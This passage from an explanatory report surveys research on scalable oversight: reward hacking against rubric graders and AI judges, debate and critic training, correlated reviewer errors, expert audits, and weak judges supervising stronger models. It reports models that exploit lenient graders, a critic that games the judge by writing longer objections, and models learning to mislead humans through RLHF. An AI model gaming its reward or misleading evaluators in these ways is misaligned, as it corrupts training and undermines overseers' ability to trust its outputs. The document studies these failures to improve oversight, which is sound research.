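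The size of this effect is in dispute. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that one of the two tasks, answering questions about stories, used stories cut so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The critics reran only one setting, with a newer model and full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that the risk is real. The original experiment is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't measure correctness than of what RLHF normally does.

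Studies from 2026 measure the problem during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with one grading model applying the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the trained model had newly begun to satisfy according to the grading model. Three stronger models then checked those decisions, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it:

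exploitation rate = weight of wrongly credited new criteria ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the grading model, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, most of what the model appeared to learn in each period was wrong according to the three checkers. The rate may be too low, because it leaves out mistakes that any of the checkers shared with the grading model.

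The grading models wrongly gave credit in three ways, each accounting for about a third of the errors. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited statements that the answer only implied, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. For example, a grading model might give an answer that states only the dose full credit for the criterion "states the dose and the daily maximum". Experts could prevent some of these errors by splitting such a criterion in two.

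A model can also be trained against its critic, and the critic can exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They then trained the same model to act as a critic too. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes for its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. With the critic, accuracy held up for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training with an answer key. The version with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, which may partly explain why accuracy held up for longer.

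In the first attempts, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer objections until it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left too little room for some valid objections.

Authors can exploit an AI reviewer without training a model. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model scientific papers, each with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite them. AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average, although only the style had changed. If experts' pay depended on a reviewer model's approval, they would have a reason to rewrite their work in the same way.

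### How well the defences work

A better grading model helps a lot. When the Scale AI researchers used GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But the better grader didn't correct faults in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

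Updating the rubric can close a loophole once someone has found it. In an experiment in *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent learned to fill its actions with text that looked like complicated code, which caused the judge to approve them wrongly. Adding a check on style stopped this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions rubrics that change during training, and rules against specific faults, as ways to reduce reward hacking. RubricArmor finds some loopholes before training starts by searching for bad answers that satisfy a rubric.

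A fresh reviewer model may catch flaws that training has hidden from the old one, but the correlations above limit how many. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT, Claude and Grok made errors together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If each is wrong 8% of the time, a second model would also be wrong on about 62% of the first one's mistakes (8% × 7.7). A weaker model that is wrong 34% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.07 with the first model's, would repeat only about 45% of them. But it would also object to many correct answers, so it would be better at choosing items for experts to check than at making the final decision.

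In a held-out expert audit, experts judge a random sample of the trained model's answers without seeing the reviewer model's comments. The developer must not train on their verdicts, because the audit would then become another training target. The Scale AI study shows the value of an outside measure, though it used an existing medical test rather than a panel of experts. With the weak grading model, performance on that test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have kept the worse model.

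Experts have to audit enough answers to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 12%. In samples of 200 answers, experts would find about 10 errors before the change and 24 after, a difference of roughly two and a half times its standard error. In samples of 50, they would find two or three errors before and about six after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

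The Scale AI researchers also found a warning sign that can be measured without a judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As a model learns what the rubric asks for, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak grading model, they stopped moving closer at about the point where real improvement ended. A developer could use this method to decide when to stop training or order an audit, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

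### When every expert gets the same objections

A reviewer model can make experts' work less varied even when all its objections are correct. If fifty experts write rubrics for similar questions and each receives the same five suggestions, the rubrics will become more alike, and all of them may omit a concern that the model never raises.

Baumann and colleagues generated AI peer reviews of 60 papers and found that AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more similar to each other than human reviews were, on a measure that combines wording and content. The AI reviewers also asked the same questions about very different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas no such phrase appeared in even 1% of human reviews.

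Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked at the problems that reviewers raise instead of their wording, using

overlap = problems that both reviews raise ÷ number of problems in the shorter list

At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of a paper rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. A third review added 5.46 problems that weren't in the first two, down from 6.12. In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector marked as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unmarked pairs for the same paper. When a model polished or rewrote older human reviews, overlap rose by less than 1 point, so similar wording explains only part of this difference.

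These figures don't prove that AI caused the change. Overlap also rose among unmarked reviews, and reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't. Gusev used language models to extract and match the problems, and AI systems wrote the paper's text. The reviewers chose to use AI for their reviews, whereas experts in a training project would receive flags on work they had already written.

The loss of variety can build up if developers train new reviewer models on the results. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the share of AI-written reviews in a model's training data from none to all. Training on AI-written reviews made ratings cluster more tightly and judgements vary less. A system's design also affects variety. On the diversity measure in *ScholarPeer* (2026), human committees scored 0.43, a system of several cooperating AI agents scored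 0.31, and models fine-tuned to write reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02. Developers can preserve some variety by having experts finish a draft before they see any flags, and by giving different experts reviewer models that check for different things.

Experts might also lose skill. A physician who expects a model to catch every missed drug interaction may stop looking for them, and then notice fewer when the model is wrong or unavailable. This is a conjecture for experts who train models, because the DeepMind, ICLR and CriticGPT experiments didn't test whether people who had used a reviewer model for months were less skilled without it than people who had worked without one. The DeepMind raters became more accurate with practice, and some had probably practised with AI help, so such help doesn't necessarily prevent learning. But checking single sentences for a study is very different from years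 of professional work. A developer could test for a loss of skill by randomly assigning experts to work with or without the reviewer model for several months, then giving both groups the same tasks without it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

If models come to know more than the experts who supervise them, those experts will need help from reviewer models that can still find the mistakes. Much of the hope for this rests on checking an answer being easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual argument that producing an answer requires searching through many possibilities, while checking requires looking at only one. Anyone who can check answers can also produce them by trying candidates until one passes, but the search may take far too long. The paper adds that when quality can only be judged approximately, choosing the answer that passes makes a good result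 more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) supports the idea with very difficult mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, and each model checked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would get the same score for checking as for writing, so the result shows only that the models recognised some of their own mistakes, not that they would find most of them.

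Checking an answer can be harder than producing one when a question has many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of drawing two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. This is easy to do, for instance by giving one network more lines than the other. But if a checker receives two large networks with the same number of points and lines, it can be very hard to tell whether they are the same network drawn differently. Similarly, a lawyer can write one valid contract clause by following a familiar template, while a reviewer must be able to judge any clause that someone might submit.

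Checking also depends on knowing what to check for. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that applying a list of acceptable answers is a checking task, but writing the list is a producing task, with the same risk of leaving something out. A model may therefore apply a rubric well and still not notice that an important criterion is missing.

Recognising a plain fact is only sometimes easier than recalling it. People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, but only within a certain range of exposure to a fact during training. A reviewer model may therefore be able to check moderately familiar facts but not the obscure ones that experts are hired to supply. Models may also be able to solve many problems but not refute wrong solutions to them, as REFUTE showed for programs.

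### Can weaker judges supervise stronger models?

Recent experiments use a weaker judge and a stronger model to simulate a future in which models surpass their supervisors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the weaker judge's decisions in three pairs, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

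Debate helped people more than it helped AI judges in experiments by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific topics in front of non-experts, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief. When people instead questioned a single model that argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after), so a second chance to answer doesn't explain the gain from debate.

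Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate, as expected if their errors were correlated. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of people voted, with some votes counting more than others.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work through their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. It beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. The method is weak when both models share a mistake, because they have no disagreement to resolve and the judge sees only that they agree.

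Developers could also ask less of the weaker party. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, weaker models helped a stronger one without having to solve the tasks or give a final verdict. An expert could similarly help a model that knows more than she does overall, for example by pointing out a false assumption about how hospitals work. But that study needed known answers to select its critiques, and the debate experiments needed them to measure success. One condition for a critic to help was that it be better than the judge, and a developer can't test this directly when no expert can confirm the model's answer.
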